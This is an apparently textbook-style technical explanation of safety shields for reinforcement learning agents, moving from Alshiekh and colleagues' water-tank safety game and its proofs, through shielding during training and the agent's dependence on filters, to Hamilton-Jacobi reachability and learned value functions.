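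Alshiekh and colleagues' abstraction divides the water level into 100 bands of one litre, numbered 0 to 99. With the valve open, the tank gains between $1-1=0$ and $2-0=2$ litres each second, so the level stays the same or rises by one or two bands. With the valve closed, the level stays the same or falls by one band. The agent has to keep the level between 1 and 99.

The game has 602 states. Combining the specification automaton's six valve states with the 100 levels gives 600. Alshiekh and colleagues add one error state for all rule violations and one "paradise state", in which the agent has won, for all departures from the abstraction.

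It is small enough to solve by hand. During the first two seconds after a switch, the agent has no choice, because moving the valve would break the rule about wear. The first round of the algorithm therefore adds these positions:

- the valve has been closed for one or two seconds and the level is 1, so it could fall to 0;
- the valve has been open for one or two seconds and the level is 98 or 99, so it could reach 100.

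The second round adds the positions that can lead to these. If the valve has been closed for one second at level 2, the level may be 1 a second later with the valve still stuck. If it has been open for one second at level 96 or 97, the level may be 98 or 99 a second later.

The third round adds nothing. Once the valve has held its position for three seconds, the agent can switch it if waiting is dangerous and wait if switching is dangerous. At no level are both dangerous. This leaves nine supercritical positions:

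| Time since the last switch | Valve closed | Valve open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | levels 1 and 2 | levels 96 to 99 |
| 2 seconds | level 1 | levels 98 and 99 |
| 3 seconds or more | none | none |

The shield's limits follow from the table. If the agent opens the valve at level 93, the level can rise to 95, 97 and then 99, when the agent can close it again. If the agent opens the valve at level 94, the level can rise to 96, 98 and then 100, and the tank overflows. The shield must therefore block opening the valve above level 93.

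At the other end, if the agent closes the valve at level 4, the level may fall to 3, 2 and then 1. The agent can then reopen the valve, and the level won't fall further because the lowest inflow equals the highest outflow. If the agent closes the valve at level 3, the level can fall to 2, 1 and then 0. An open valve must therefore stay open until the level reaches 4.

Alshiekh and colleagues say that the valve opens when the water gets too low and stays open until level 4. By this arithmetic, the level at which the valve must open is different from the level at which it may close again. A valve that has been closed for three seconds doesn't have to open until the level drops to 1.

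| Valve position for the last 3 seconds or more | Valve must be open next | Agent may choose | Valve must be closed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | level 1 | levels 2 to 93 | levels 94 to 99 |
| Open | levels 1 to 3 | levels 4 to 97 | levels 98 and 99 |

Computing this shield took less than a second, and computing one for a game like Pac-Man, with one ghost on a 5-by-18 grid, took less than seven seconds.

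### Two proofs and their assumptions

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct and that they interfere as little as possible.

A shield is correct if the agent never breaks the specification and always has at least one action available. The proof shows that the game starts in $W$ and never leaves it. At every position in $W$, the shield allows at least one action, and every allowed action leads to another position in $W$ regardless of what the environment does. Since $W$ contains no position in which the agent has broken a rule while the abstraction still holds, the agent can break a rule only after the abstraction has turned out to be wrong.

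This proof assumes nothing about the agent, which could be untrained or even trained to empty the tank. But it assumes that the abstraction covers everything the real system can do and that the starting position is in $W$. The shield also has to receive correct observations, which it wouldn't with a faulty level gauge, and the environment has to carry out the action the shield passes on, which a sticking valve could prevent.

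The second proof shows that the shield blocks only actions it has to block. If it blocks an action $a$, then the opponent could force a violation after $a$ using only responses that the abstraction allows. Alshiekh and colleagues construct a second environment in which every response the abstraction allows has a probability above zero. A violation of a safety property always occurs within finitely many steps, so in this environment it has a positive probability whatever the agent does after $a$. For example, if a rise of 0, 1 or 2 litres is equally likely in each second, an agent that opens the valve at level 94 causes an overflow with probability $(1/3)^3 = 1/27$. The designer can't rule out that the second environment is the real one, so a shield that guarantees safety has to block $a$.

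*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives a shorter explanation using only the terms of the game. A blocked action would take the agent out of the winning region, to a state from which no strategy guarantees a win.

Minimum interference holds only relative to the abstraction, so a shield can still block actions that are safe in the real system. Suppose the pipe never delivers more than 1.5 litres per second. Opening the valve at level 94 would then be harmless, because three seconds would add at most 4.5 litres. But the shield would still block it, because the abstraction allows for 2 litres per second. The proof also treats any nonzero probability of failure as unacceptable.

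### When the environment breaks the model

Suppose the tank leaks 3 litres in one second while the valve is closed. The abstraction allows a loss of at most 1 litre, so the game moves to the paradise state, where the agent has won for good. A shield that implements the construction literally allows every action from then on, including opening the valve when the tank is full, even if the level was a comfortable 50 and the leak lasted only a second.

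The game does need a rule like this, because if impossible behaviour counted against the agent, the opponent could empty the tank in one move from any level, and no shield would exist. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that the shield only has to work in environments that conform to the abstraction. That justifies giving no guarantee after a leak, but it doesn't justify ceasing to protect the tank.

Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, had already criticised this feature of methods that construct systems automatically from specifications. Their example is a flight control system designed on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at the same time. When the 101st plane appears, the assumption is false and the specification counts as satisfied whatever the system does next. The system could then stop serving planes altogether, when it would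 be far better to respond a little more slowly or ignore only the extra plane.

A system can also satisfy its specification by making an assumption false. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises to win if no player on the team is injured, and can keep the promise by injuring one. A shield can't make the assumptions about a water tank false, but an abstraction for a self-driving car might include the assumption that other drivers keep their distance. The shield could then allow a manoeuvre that leaves them no room to do so.

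Bloem and colleagues review several ways to handle violated assumptions and conclude that each has shortcomings. One method makes the system tolerate up to $k$ violations, if it has enough time to recover before the next ones. Another adds recovery moves for cases where the system can still meet its specification after a violation if the environment returns to normal. A third is designed to ensure that a small violation of the assumptions causes only a small violation of the rules. The repair method of Georgescu and colleagues goes further by changing the assumptions and computing a new shield.

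A simpler fix for the tank is to restart the shield from the current readings instead of leaving it in the paradise state, since the level and the time since the last switch are both easy to measure. The guarantee then holds again if the leak has stopped and the new position is in the safe set.

### The price of assuming the worst

A worst-case shield treats likely and unlikely events alike, which Könighofer and colleagues concede may be too conservative. For the tank, the shield restricts the agent only slightly. Once the valve is free to move, the agent can choose freely at 92 of the 99 permitted levels if the valve is closed and at 94 if it is open.

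Suppose the tank changes slightly, so that up to 1.5 litres per second can flow out. The tank can then lose half a litre per second even with the valve open, so an opponent who always chooses the highest outflow and the lowest inflow can empty a full tank in about 200 seconds. The backward algorithm therefore adds every level to the lost states, and no shield exists, even if people almost never draw water at the full rate for more than a few seconds.

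How much a shield restricts the agent therefore depends on how far the lost states spread from the error states. In a drone simulation by Könighofer and colleagues, the wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course in each cell. A shield that allowed no risk made the drone fly around a building, which lowered its final reward. With shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk of a crash within 20 steps, the drone flew between the buildings. These agents learned faster and received more reward than both the agent with the zero-risk shield and the one with no shield.

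In the other simulation, the shield treated a second drone as an opponent that was trying to cause a collision. Despite this very pessimistic assumption, the shielded agent earned about as much reward as the unshielded one, learned in a fraction of the time and never collided. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar benefit in a grid world called AgentCaught, where the shield kept the agent away from the adversary so that the agent could focus on its task. Presumably these agents had enough room to avoid an opponent without losing much reward, whereas the wind made the only short route risky.

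Some of the caution comes from a coarse abstraction, and better measurements can reduce it. If an engineer established that the pipe delivers at most 1.5 litres per second, a finer abstraction would let the agent open the valve at level 94. The rest comes from ignoring how likely each outcome is. Removing that part requires estimating probabilities, and Könighofer and colleagues note that there may not be enough data to do so.

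If a system runs for long enough, even a very unlikely failure will eventually happen, so a shield that limits the probability of failure can usually guarantee that limit only for a limited period. Without a time limit, it would be almost as conservative as a worst-case shield. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) shows that no probabilistic shield can combine the strongest guarantees of safety and permissiveness. A worst-case shield provides both, relative to its abstraction.

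## Blocking or replacing unsafe actions while an agent learns

After computing the safe actions, an engineer can have the shield either limit the agent to those actions in advance or replace an unsafe choice before it is carried out. Both methods keep the agent safe relative to the model, but they also change the experience the agent learns from.

### Restricting the choice in advance

A pre-shield gives the agent a new list of safe actions at every step. It also reads the agent's choice because it may need to update its records, such as how long ago the water tank's valve last switched.

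Most programs implement the list as a mask. A neural network gives each action $a$ a score $z_a$, and the program normally turns the scores into probabilities proportional to $e^{z_a}$. With a mask $\nu(s,a)$, which is 1 for safe actions and 0 for all others, the probabilities become

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}\,\nu(s,a)}{\sum_j e^{z_j}\,\nu(s,j)}.$$

If four actions have equal scores and the shield blocks one, the other three each get a probability of one third. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives a theoretical justification for masking actions in policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly to make rewarding actions more likely.

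With pre-shielding, the agent still chooses the action, but its learning algorithm has to accept a mask that marks which actions are allowed. Könighofer and colleagues note that common algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning have masked versions, and that pre-shielding can be hard to add to an algorithm without one. If no action in a state is safe enough, the tools in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* let the agent choose from the least risky ones.

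### Correcting the choice afterwards

A post-shield works with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that is no longer being trained. The agent doesn't need any information about the shield.

The designer has to decide which safe action to substitute. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the substitute is arbitrary but fixed in advance. Könighofer and colleagues suggest substituting an action similar to the agent's choice. The *Easy-to-Use Shielding* tools let the user pick a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the agent currently rates highest.

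If the agent submits a ranked list of actions, the shield has to choose a substitute itself only when every action on the list is unsafe. A list that ranks every action gives the same result as a mask, because the environment always carries out the agent's highest-ranked safe action.

### What to record for a rejected action

After a replacement, the agent has proposed one action and received the reward for another. Take the hot-water tank at level 95 with the valve closed. The agent proposes to open the valve, the shield keeps it closed, and a reward $r$ arrives that depends on the heater's energy use. Q-learning, a standard method that stores an estimated value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state, would now make the update

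$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $s'$ the next state. But it isn't obvious whether $a$ should be "open" or "closed", or whether $r$ should include a penalty. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey and benchmark, distinguishes four ways to record such a step:

| Name in the benchmark | What the agent records | What it learns about opening the valve |
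|---|---|---|
| Naive | "open" with the reward for staying closed | opening is as good as staying closed |
| Adaption penalty | "open" with that reward minus a penalty | opening is worse |
| Safe action | "closed" with its own reward | nothing |
| Both | "open" with a penalty, and "closed" with its own reward | opening is worse, and how good staying closed is |

With the naive method, the two actions lead to the same next state and the same reward, so they end up with the same value and the agent has no reason to prefer the safe one. This does no harm while the shield is running.

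If the agent records only the safe action, its estimate for opening the valve stays at its initial value. If that value is high, the agent will keep proposing to open the valve and the shield will keep blocking it, so the agent may get little practice with any other safe actions.

With a penalty, the agent can learn to avoid the unsafe action without causing a real overflow. In principle, the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged, because the agent can avoid it by proposing the substitute action itself. During learning, however, an agent that generalises between states, or that accounts for its own random exploration, may learn to stay farther from danger than necessary.

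Alshiekh and colleagues compared some of these choices in a 15-by-9 grid world, where a robot had to visit two regions without hitting a wall or a moving opponent. The agent always updated its value for the action that was carried out. For rejected actions, it recorded either a penalty or the substitute's reward. Only the agent that proposed three ranked actions and received no penalties found the shortest path. Agents that proposed one action, or received penalties, learned a worse one. The reason isn't clear, since the agent used a plain table of values and neither side effect applies to it.

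When a shield replaces an action, the choice of whether to credit the reward to the proposed action or the substitute depends on the learning algorithm. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the substitute. That suits Q-learning, which can learn from actions the agent did not choose. Policy-gradient methods normally assume that the agent's own policy produced the recorded action. For these methods, *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier proof by Gros and colleagues that the agent gets an unbiased learning signal if it credits the substitute's results to the action it proposed.

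### When many proposals become the same action

When actions are continuous, a post-shield often uses projection, which replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Suppose a car can safely steer up to 10 degrees to the right. If the agent proposes 15 or 40 degrees, the shield changes the angle to 10, so both proposals earn the same reward.

This is a problem for actor-critic methods, in which a critic network estimates how good each action is and an actor network shifts its actions in the direction that raises the estimate. A perfect critic gives the same estimate for every angle above 10 degrees, so an actor that proposes 40 gets no indication that it should turn less, even if the best angle is 5. Markgraf and colleagues showed this in one state of a simulated quadrotor task. After 50 updates the actor was still proposing unsafe actions, and projecting them onto the safe set did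 not produce the best safe action. An inaccurate critic may reduce the problem, because its errors create a slope where there should be none.

The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the correction, such as $w\lVert u - u^{\varphi}\rVert^2$, where $u$ is the proposed action, $u^{\varphi}$ the safe one and $w$ a weight. The proposal of 15 degrees then receives a penalty of $25w$ and the proposal of 40 a penalty of $900w$, so the actor can learn to propose actions closer to the safe one. Markgraf and colleagues report that agents with proportional penalties often did better than agents with constant penalties or none, in simulation and on real quadrotors. But the penalty changes the quantity the agent maximises, and the designer has to find a suitable $w$.

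Another approach treats the projection as the last layer of the actor and computes gradients through it. But the gradient is still zero, because changing the proposal from 40 to 39 degrees leaves the output at 10. In Markgraf and colleagues' experiments, this loss of information did more harm than it did when the projection was part of the environment. With suitable penalties, though, putting the projection in the actor worked as well as or better than putting it in the environment.

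### Why learning still converges

A shield interferes with the agent's actions, so one might expect it to invalidate proofs that a learning algorithm eventually finds the best policy. It doesn't, as long as the shield stays fixed. Write $\phi(s,a)$ for the action that the environment receives when the agent proposes $a$ in state $s$. From the agent's side, the world then behaves as follows:

$$P_{\phi}(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s, \phi(s,a)), \qquad r_{\phi}(s,a) = r(s, \phi(s,a)).$$

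When a shield replaces an agent's unsafe actions, the transition probabilities and rewards the agent experiences are those of another Markov decision process (MDP). An algorithm that converges on every MDP therefore still converges with the shield in place. The same is true of a pre-shield, because removing actions from an MDP leaves an MDP. Alshiekh and colleagues made this argument in their original work on shielded learning.

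If the shield has a memory, the agent must be able to observe that memory. An agent that sees only a tank level of 50 litres can't tell whether the valve switched one second ago or ten, so the shield may allow the agent to close the valve on one occasion and stop it on another. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore give the agent the shield's state along with the environment's. This is unnecessary if the shield's decisions depend only on the environment's current state.

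*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that learns the best policy under a perfect safety filter achieves the same return as the best safe policy. A perfect filter intervenes only when an action could take the system out of the largest possible safe set. It leaves a policy that is already safe unchanged, so the best return with the filter is at least as high as that of the best safe policy. The return can't be higher, because any policy run through the filter is itself safe.

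With a more cautious shield, the agent can still converge, but only to the best policy the shield permits. The theorem also doesn't cover how long learning takes. Many algorithms that use neural networks have no general proof of convergence to extend to learning with a shield.

Several common modifications break the argument because they change $\phi$ during training:

- Könighofer and colleagues list, as an advantage of shielding, that a shield can tighten or relax its risk threshold as the agent improves. While the threshold keeps moving, the agent faces a changing environment.
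- The shield may pick its substitutes at random, but according to Alshiekh and colleagues the probabilities have to stay constant. A substitute that depends on the agent's current ratings, as the *Easy-to-Use Shielding* tools allow, doesn't meet this condition.
- Some systems learn the filter alongside the policy. *FAITH* (2026) proves its equivalence result for a perfect filter and acknowledges that the learned one only approximates it, so the result gives no guarantee for the finished controller.
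- An engineer may repair the specification halfway through training, which creates a new shield.

If the shield eventually stops changing, the argument applies from then on, as long as the agent is still exploring and learning fast enough to correct what it learned earlier.

### Removing the shield after training

Alshiekh and colleagues warned against removing a shield after training. If the shield replaced unsafe actions and the agent received the reward for the replacements, the agent's best policy may include unsafe actions, because it was never penalized for choosing them. Penalties make such actions less likely but don't guarantee that none remain. An agent trained with a mask has never experienced the consequences of the blocked actions.

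*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an agent comes to depend on its filter. A simulated robot had to reach a goal in a two-dimensional world without hitting obstacles or walls. The filter corrected the robot's velocity using a barrier function, which a later section explains. Some agents also received a penalty when they proposed an unsafe velocity. The table shows how often the agents succeeded in 1,000 random test worlds.

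| Training | Filter on during the test | No filter during the test |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | not tested | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The agent trained with only the filter did worse without it than an agent that had never had one. The filter had always steered it around obstacles, so it hadn't needed to learn to avoid them itself. Adding the penalty largely removed this dependence, but the agent trained with the penalty alone did almost as well. The filter mainly prevented collisions during training and made training faster. It also helped somewhat when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the motion. The agent trained with both the filter and the penalty then succeeded in 91.7% of tests without a filter, compared with 87.6% for the agent trained with the penalty alone.

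Yang and colleagues want to do without the filter because humanoid robots have noisy sensors and little spare computing power. A real humanoid trained with both methods avoided obstacles and climbed stairs 0.3 metres high without the filter. But in the simulation, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1% to 7.3%, which would be unacceptable if a failure could injure someone.

Agents can become even more dependent on masks. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trained agents in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, most of which are invalid at any given moment. One masked agent had an average return of 45.6, which fell to −0.9 without the correct mask. They then also trained the network to predict which actions were valid. With these predictions as its mask, the agent scored 43.2, about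 the same as an agent that had never had one (43.9). The predictions were 99% accurate, which is enough to play a game well, but a predicted mask no longer comes with a proof that it blocks every unsafe action.

It is safer to keep the shield and train the agent to work with it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the agent then learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) shows a similar effect in a drifting car. Early in training, the filter changed the planned curves heavily, but the car still strayed so far from its path that runs ended early. Later, the agent planned smoother curves that needed little correction.

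### Whether shields speed up learning

Researchers often claim that shields make learning faster as well as safer. In their 2018 conference paper, Alshiekh and colleagues reported these results:

| Task | What the shield enforced | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9-by-9 grid with four bombs | no crashes, and no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | faster |
| Car driving around a block | no crashes into walls | faster |
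| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | surface before the oxygen runs out; don't surface without divers while oxygen is sufficient | none |
| Hot-water tank | water limits and valve rule | same best policy, reached much sooner |

The shielded agents broke none of these rules. In the grid, they learned faster partly because they could update on up to three rejected actions and the substitute in a single step. In Seaquest, the rules covered only surfacing, so the agent still had to learn to deal with enemies by itself. The tests were small, and Alshiekh and colleagues don't state how many runs each learning curve represents.

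In Könighofer and colleagues' experiment with a second drone, the agent received a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for each collision and a small penalty for each step. The shielded and unshielded agents both used proximal policy optimisation with default settings, and the results are averages over five runs of about 120,000 steps. The shielded agent, which had a pre-shield, learned much faster because the shield handled the hard part of the task, avoiding the other drone.

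The benefit was larger in the experiments with the *Easy-to-Use Shielding* tools, which were also averaged over five runs. In the world with an adversary, the shield allowed no risk, and the agent quickly learned to reach its goal. Without a shield, the agent's reward stayed low and the adversary caught it throughout training. In a second world, the agent crossed slippery tiles beside lava, with a 0.1 probability of slipping in the direction a tile sloped. One shield blocked any action whose risk of ending in lava was above 0.01, and the other used a threshold of 0.001. With either shield, the agent earned high rewards early on and fell into the lava a few times. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

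Experiments by Oh and colleagues suggest that a filter speeds up learning when seeking reward leads the agent towards danger. They trained a simulated car to drive fast around a circle enclosed by walls and, in a separate task, to reach a goal while avoiding four pillars and a wall, with five runs for each method. Their stricter filter simulated what would happen if a backup policy took over after each proposed action, and it prevented every violation in both tasks. On the circle, the car with this filter learned much faster than the unfiltered car and ended with a higher return. In the goal task, the filter made little difference to the speed of learning. Oh and colleagues think this is because driving faster around the circle brings the car closer to the walls, so an unfiltered learner wastes many attempts on crashes, while the shortest way to the goal often avoids the pillars anyway.

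Zabounidis and colleagues found another reason why masks help. In a long corridor, the action "descend" is useless, so an unmasked network learns to make it less likely. Because the network uses the same parameters for all states, the action also becomes less likely at the staircase, which the agent hasn't reached yet. For a simplified network with $n$ actions, they proved that the probability of descending at the staircase after $T$ updates is at most

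$$\pi_T(\text{descend} \mid \text{staircase}) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n},$$

where $K_T$ adds up the effects of all the updates made elsewhere. In Craftax, the probability fell from about 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames. With a mask, the network never lowers the score of an action for being invalid, and the probability stayed high. One unmasked agent needed 84% of its training frames to reach a return of 1.0, compared with 63% for a masked one. Most invalid actions in these games are merely useless, such as crafting without materials, but penalties for a post-shield's rejections could have the same side effect. A network that learns not to open the valve of a full tank may become reluctant to open it when the tank is nearly empty.

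Shields can also slow learning. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a post-shield's replacements may slow exploration, and that visiting unsafe states can help an agent generalise and understand its task. A shield that forbids too much may keep the agent from finding the best route, as happened with the drone in the wind when the shield allowed no risk.

Most of these comparisons also favour the shield because the shielded agent benefits from a model of the dangers, which in the grid worlds was exact, while the unshielded agent has to discover them. The learning curves show the agent's steps but not the work of building the model. That work takes almost no effort in a simulator that can generate the model from its own code. For a real machine, it could easily outweigh the time saved in training, and the main reason to use a shield would then be to prevent accidents.

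## Computing safe sets for continuous systems with reachability analysis

The backward algorithm for safety games needs a finite list of states, such as the water tank's one-litre bands. A moving machine has more quantities to track, such as position, speed and heading, and each can take any value in a range. In Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, control engineers describe this motion with a differential equation and compute a function whose sign shows whether failure is avoidable.

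### The margin and the value function

Suppose the state $x$ is a list of $n$ real numbers that changes at the rate $\dot{x} = f(x,u,d)$. The controller chooses $u$, such as braking or steering. The disturbance $d$ stands for everything else that affects the motion, such as wind, another vehicle or errors in the model. Both $u$ and $d$ have known limits.

The designer describes failure by a margin function $l(x)$, which is negative in the failure states and nowhere else. For a robot among obstacles, $l$ can be the distance to the nearest obstacle, counted as negative inside it. The value function is the smallest margin over the next $\tau$ seconds if the controller does its best and an opponent chooses the worst disturbance:

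$$V(x,\tau) = \min_{d[\cdot]}\ \max_{u(\cdot)}\ \min_{0 \le s \le \tau} l\big(x(s)\big),$$

where $x(s)$ is the state after $s$ seconds. The opponent's strategy $d[\cdot]$ can respond to past and present controls but not to future ones, as Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors*, explain. The controller doesn't know the present disturbance, so the calculation leans towards caution.

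If $V(x,\tau) \ge 0$, the controller can avoid failure for $\tau$ seconds. Increasing $\tau$ never raises $V$, because it allows more time for failure, but in safety problems $V$ often stops falling. In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) simulated a blimp flying among spherical obstacles, and its value function stopped changing after half a second. Once $V$ no longer depends on $\tau$, the states where it is non-negative form the safe set.

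### The equation behind the value function

The equation for $V$ is easier to understand in discrete steps. For a system without disturbance, *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives the rule

$$V(s) = \min\big\{\, l(s),\ \max_a V(s') \,\big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The value is the lower of the present margin and the best value the controller can reach in one step. Like Hans and colleagues' formula for the lowest future reward, this is a numerical version of the backward algorithm.

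If the steps shrink to zero and an opponent joins in, the rule becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

$$\min\Big\{\, l(x) - V,\ \ H(x,\nabla V) - \frac{\partial V}{\partial \tau} \Big\} = 0, \qquad V(x,0) = l(x),$$

$$H(x,\nabla V) = \max_u \min_d\ \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d).$$

- The term $l(x) - V$ compares the margin now with the smallest margin over the whole period. It can't be negative, because the period includes the present.
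- The gradient $\nabla V$ shows how $V$ depends on each state variable, so $\nabla V \cdot f$ is the rate at which $V$ changes as the system moves. $H$, the Hamiltonian, is the highest rate the controller can secure against the worst disturbance.
- The derivative $\partial V/\partial\tau$ is the effect of having to survive a little longer. The remaining time shrinks as the system moves, so the equation subtracts this derivative to get the total rate of change.
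- The outer minimum means that neither term is negative and at least one is zero. Either the smallest margin is occurring now, or it lies ahead and $V$ stays constant under the best play on both sides.
- The condition $V(x,0)=l(x)$ gives the starting point. With no time left, only the present margin counts, and the computation lengthens the period from there.

### A car approaching a wall

A car at distance $z$ from a wall drives towards it at speed $v$. The driver can change the speed at any rate $u$ between $-a$ and $a$, but the car doesn't reverse. Its motion is $\dot{z} = -v$, $\dot{v} = u$, and the margin is $l = z$.

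Full braking is the best the controller can do. The car then stops after $v/a$ seconds and travels $v^2/(2a)$ on the way, so

$$V(z,v) = z - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The car is safe exactly when its distance is at least $v^2/(2a)$. At 20 m/s with $a = 5$ m/s², that is $400/10 = 40$ metres.

This function satisfies the equation. Its gradient is $(1, -v/a)$, so $V$ changes at the rate

$$\nabla V \cdot f = -v - \frac{v}{a}\,u = -v\Big(1 + \frac{u}{a}\Big).$$

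The highest possible rate is zero, at $u=-a$, so $H=0$. The settled $V$ doesn't depend on $\tau$, so the second term is zero. The first term is $v^2/(2a)$, which is never negative.

The calculation has to cover at least the time the car needs to stop, which is four seconds when braking from 20 m/s. The car travels 30 metres in the first two seconds, so a two-second calculation would classify a car 35 metres away as safe, although it can't stop in time. A disturbance makes the safe set smaller. If a wet road can reduce the braking by up to 1 m/s², the opponent always applies the full reduction, and the required distance rises from 40 to 50 metres.

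### The resulting filter

The filter lets the driver control the car while $V > 0$ and brakes fully when $V = 0$. At 60 metres and 20 m/s, the driver may still accelerate. At 40 metres and the same speed, the formula for $\nabla V \cdot f$ shows that anything less than full braking ($u=-a$) makes $V$ negative and takes the car out of the safe set.

For other systems, the filter replaces the driver's choice with the control that attains the maximum in $H$. Borquez and colleagues call this the least restrictive filter, which corresponds to a shield with minimum interference.

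### Why grids fail in high dimensions

Few systems have a formula like the car's, so the usual method is to store $V$ at the points of a grid and solve the equation numerically. For the blimp, which has four state variables, Borquez and colleagues used a grid of 81 × 81 × 41 × 21 points, or about 5.6 million.

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per axis, a system with two variables needs 10,000 points, one with three needs a million, and one with six needs $10^{12}$. Storing one four-byte number at each of those $10^{12}$ points would take four terabytes. A full model of a quadrotor has 13 variables and would need $10^{26}$ points. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, put the practical limit at about six variables. Some larger systems split into independent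 parts that engineers can solve separately, but most don't.

### Learning the value function

DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network. A common version writes the value function as

$$V_\theta(x,\tau) = l(x) + \tau\, N_\theta(x,\tau),$$

where $N_\theta$ is the network's output. This has the right value at $\tau=0$ whatever the network computes. Training picks random states and times, inserts $V_\theta$ into the variational inequality and adjusts the network to bring the left-hand side closer to zero. It starts with short periods and gradually lengthens them. The true value function isn't needed at any stage.

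Feng and colleagues found that this training signal can be too weak. They tested DeepReach on a drone that moves only up and down between floor and ceiling, a problem small enough to solve on a grid. Ordinary DeepReach produced a safe set that was far too optimistic. They then trained the network on approximate values from simulation as well as on the equation. To compute these values, a program takes each of many sampled states, tries 100 variations of a control sequence, keeps the one with the largest minimum margin, and repeats this ten times.

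The table shows how much of the state space each method could verify as safe, at a level explained below.

| System | State variables | Ordinary DeepReach | With simulated values | Training time with simulated values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2, plus a fixed parameter | 0% | 24.6% | 0.1 hours |
| Model racing car | 7 | 0% | 76.1% | 5 hours |
| Quadrotor near a pillar | 13 | 71.3% | 93.7% | 3 hours |
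| Publisher-subscriber test problem | 40 | 38.2% | 97.1% | 2.8 hours |

For the vertical drone, the true safe set fills 26.2% of the state space, so the new method recovered nearly all of it. The racing car took longer than the quadrotor despite having about half as many variables, because its track and tyre behaviour make the value function more complicated.

Feng and colleagues also used the racing car's value function to filter the actions of a controller that imitated an expert. In 30 simulated runs from verified states, the unfiltered car always crashed, after 36 metres on average. The filtered car never crashed within the 25-second runs and covered 187 metres on average. Thirty runs are too few, however, to rule out a true crash rate of several per cent.

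### Checking a learned safe set

A network can make mistakes anywhere, so the states where $V_\theta \ge 0$ are only a candidate safe set. Feng and colleagues check it statistically, using simulated runs of the learned safety policy, and then raise the threshold from zero to some $\delta$ to allow for the errors they find. For the table above, they required that at most one in 1,000 states with $V_\theta > \delta$ be unsafe, with a confidence of $1-10^{-16}$. An entry of 0% in the table means that no useful set was left.

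The one-in-1,000 figure applies to states sampled uniformly from the set. A filter may encounter very different states, because it lets an aggressive controller go right up to the set's boundary, where a small error in $V_\theta$ can make an unsafe state look safe.

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, prove an error bound for every state instead. They use a solver for formulas over the real numbers to search for a point where $V_\theta$ violates the equation by more than $\epsilon_2$, or the starting condition by more than $\epsilon_1$. If no such point exists, $V_\theta$ differs from the true value by at most $\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2\tau$ everywhere. If the solver finds one, they train the network further near that point and search again.

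Solanki and colleagues' example has the same dynamics as the braking car, with a position and a speed that the controller can change at a limited rate. The network had a single layer of 16 neurons. The solver took 23 minutes to prove an error bound of 0.30 and 92 minutes to prove the final bound of 0.243. It then found a counterexample to a tighter bound, and further training couldn't remove the problem. They acknowledge that the solver limits the size of the network. Feng and colleagues' networks had three layers of 512 neurons, so proofs of this kind are still far from covering the systems for which engineers need neural networks.

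### Making errors fall on the safe side

Ordinary training penalizes overestimates and underestimates of $V$ equally. For a filter, an underestimate only restricts the driver, while an overestimate can cause a crash. The value function also has kinks, for instance where passing an obstacle on the left or the right is equally good. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) proves that, without disturbance, a function that satisfies the equation everywhere except at such kinks can lie above the true value but never below it.

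They therefore train the network towards a subsolution, a function $W$ that meets two weaker conditions:

$$W \le l \qquad\text{and}\qquad H(x,\nabla W) - \frac{\partial W}{\partial \tau} \ge 0 \ \text{ wherever } W \ge 0.$$

If the system starts in a state with $W \ge 0$ and always applies the control that raises $W$ fastest, the second condition ensures that $W$ never decreases, so it stays non-negative. The first condition ensures that the margin $l$ is at least as large as $W$, so the system never fails. Every state with $W \ge 0$ is therefore safe.

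For the car, $W = z - v^2/8$ is a subsolution. It corresponds to braking at 4 m/s² instead of the 5 m/s² available, and so requires 50 metres at 20 m/s. The function $z - v^2/12$ corresponds to braking at 6 m/s² and violates the second condition, since $H = -v/6$ is negative when the car is moving.

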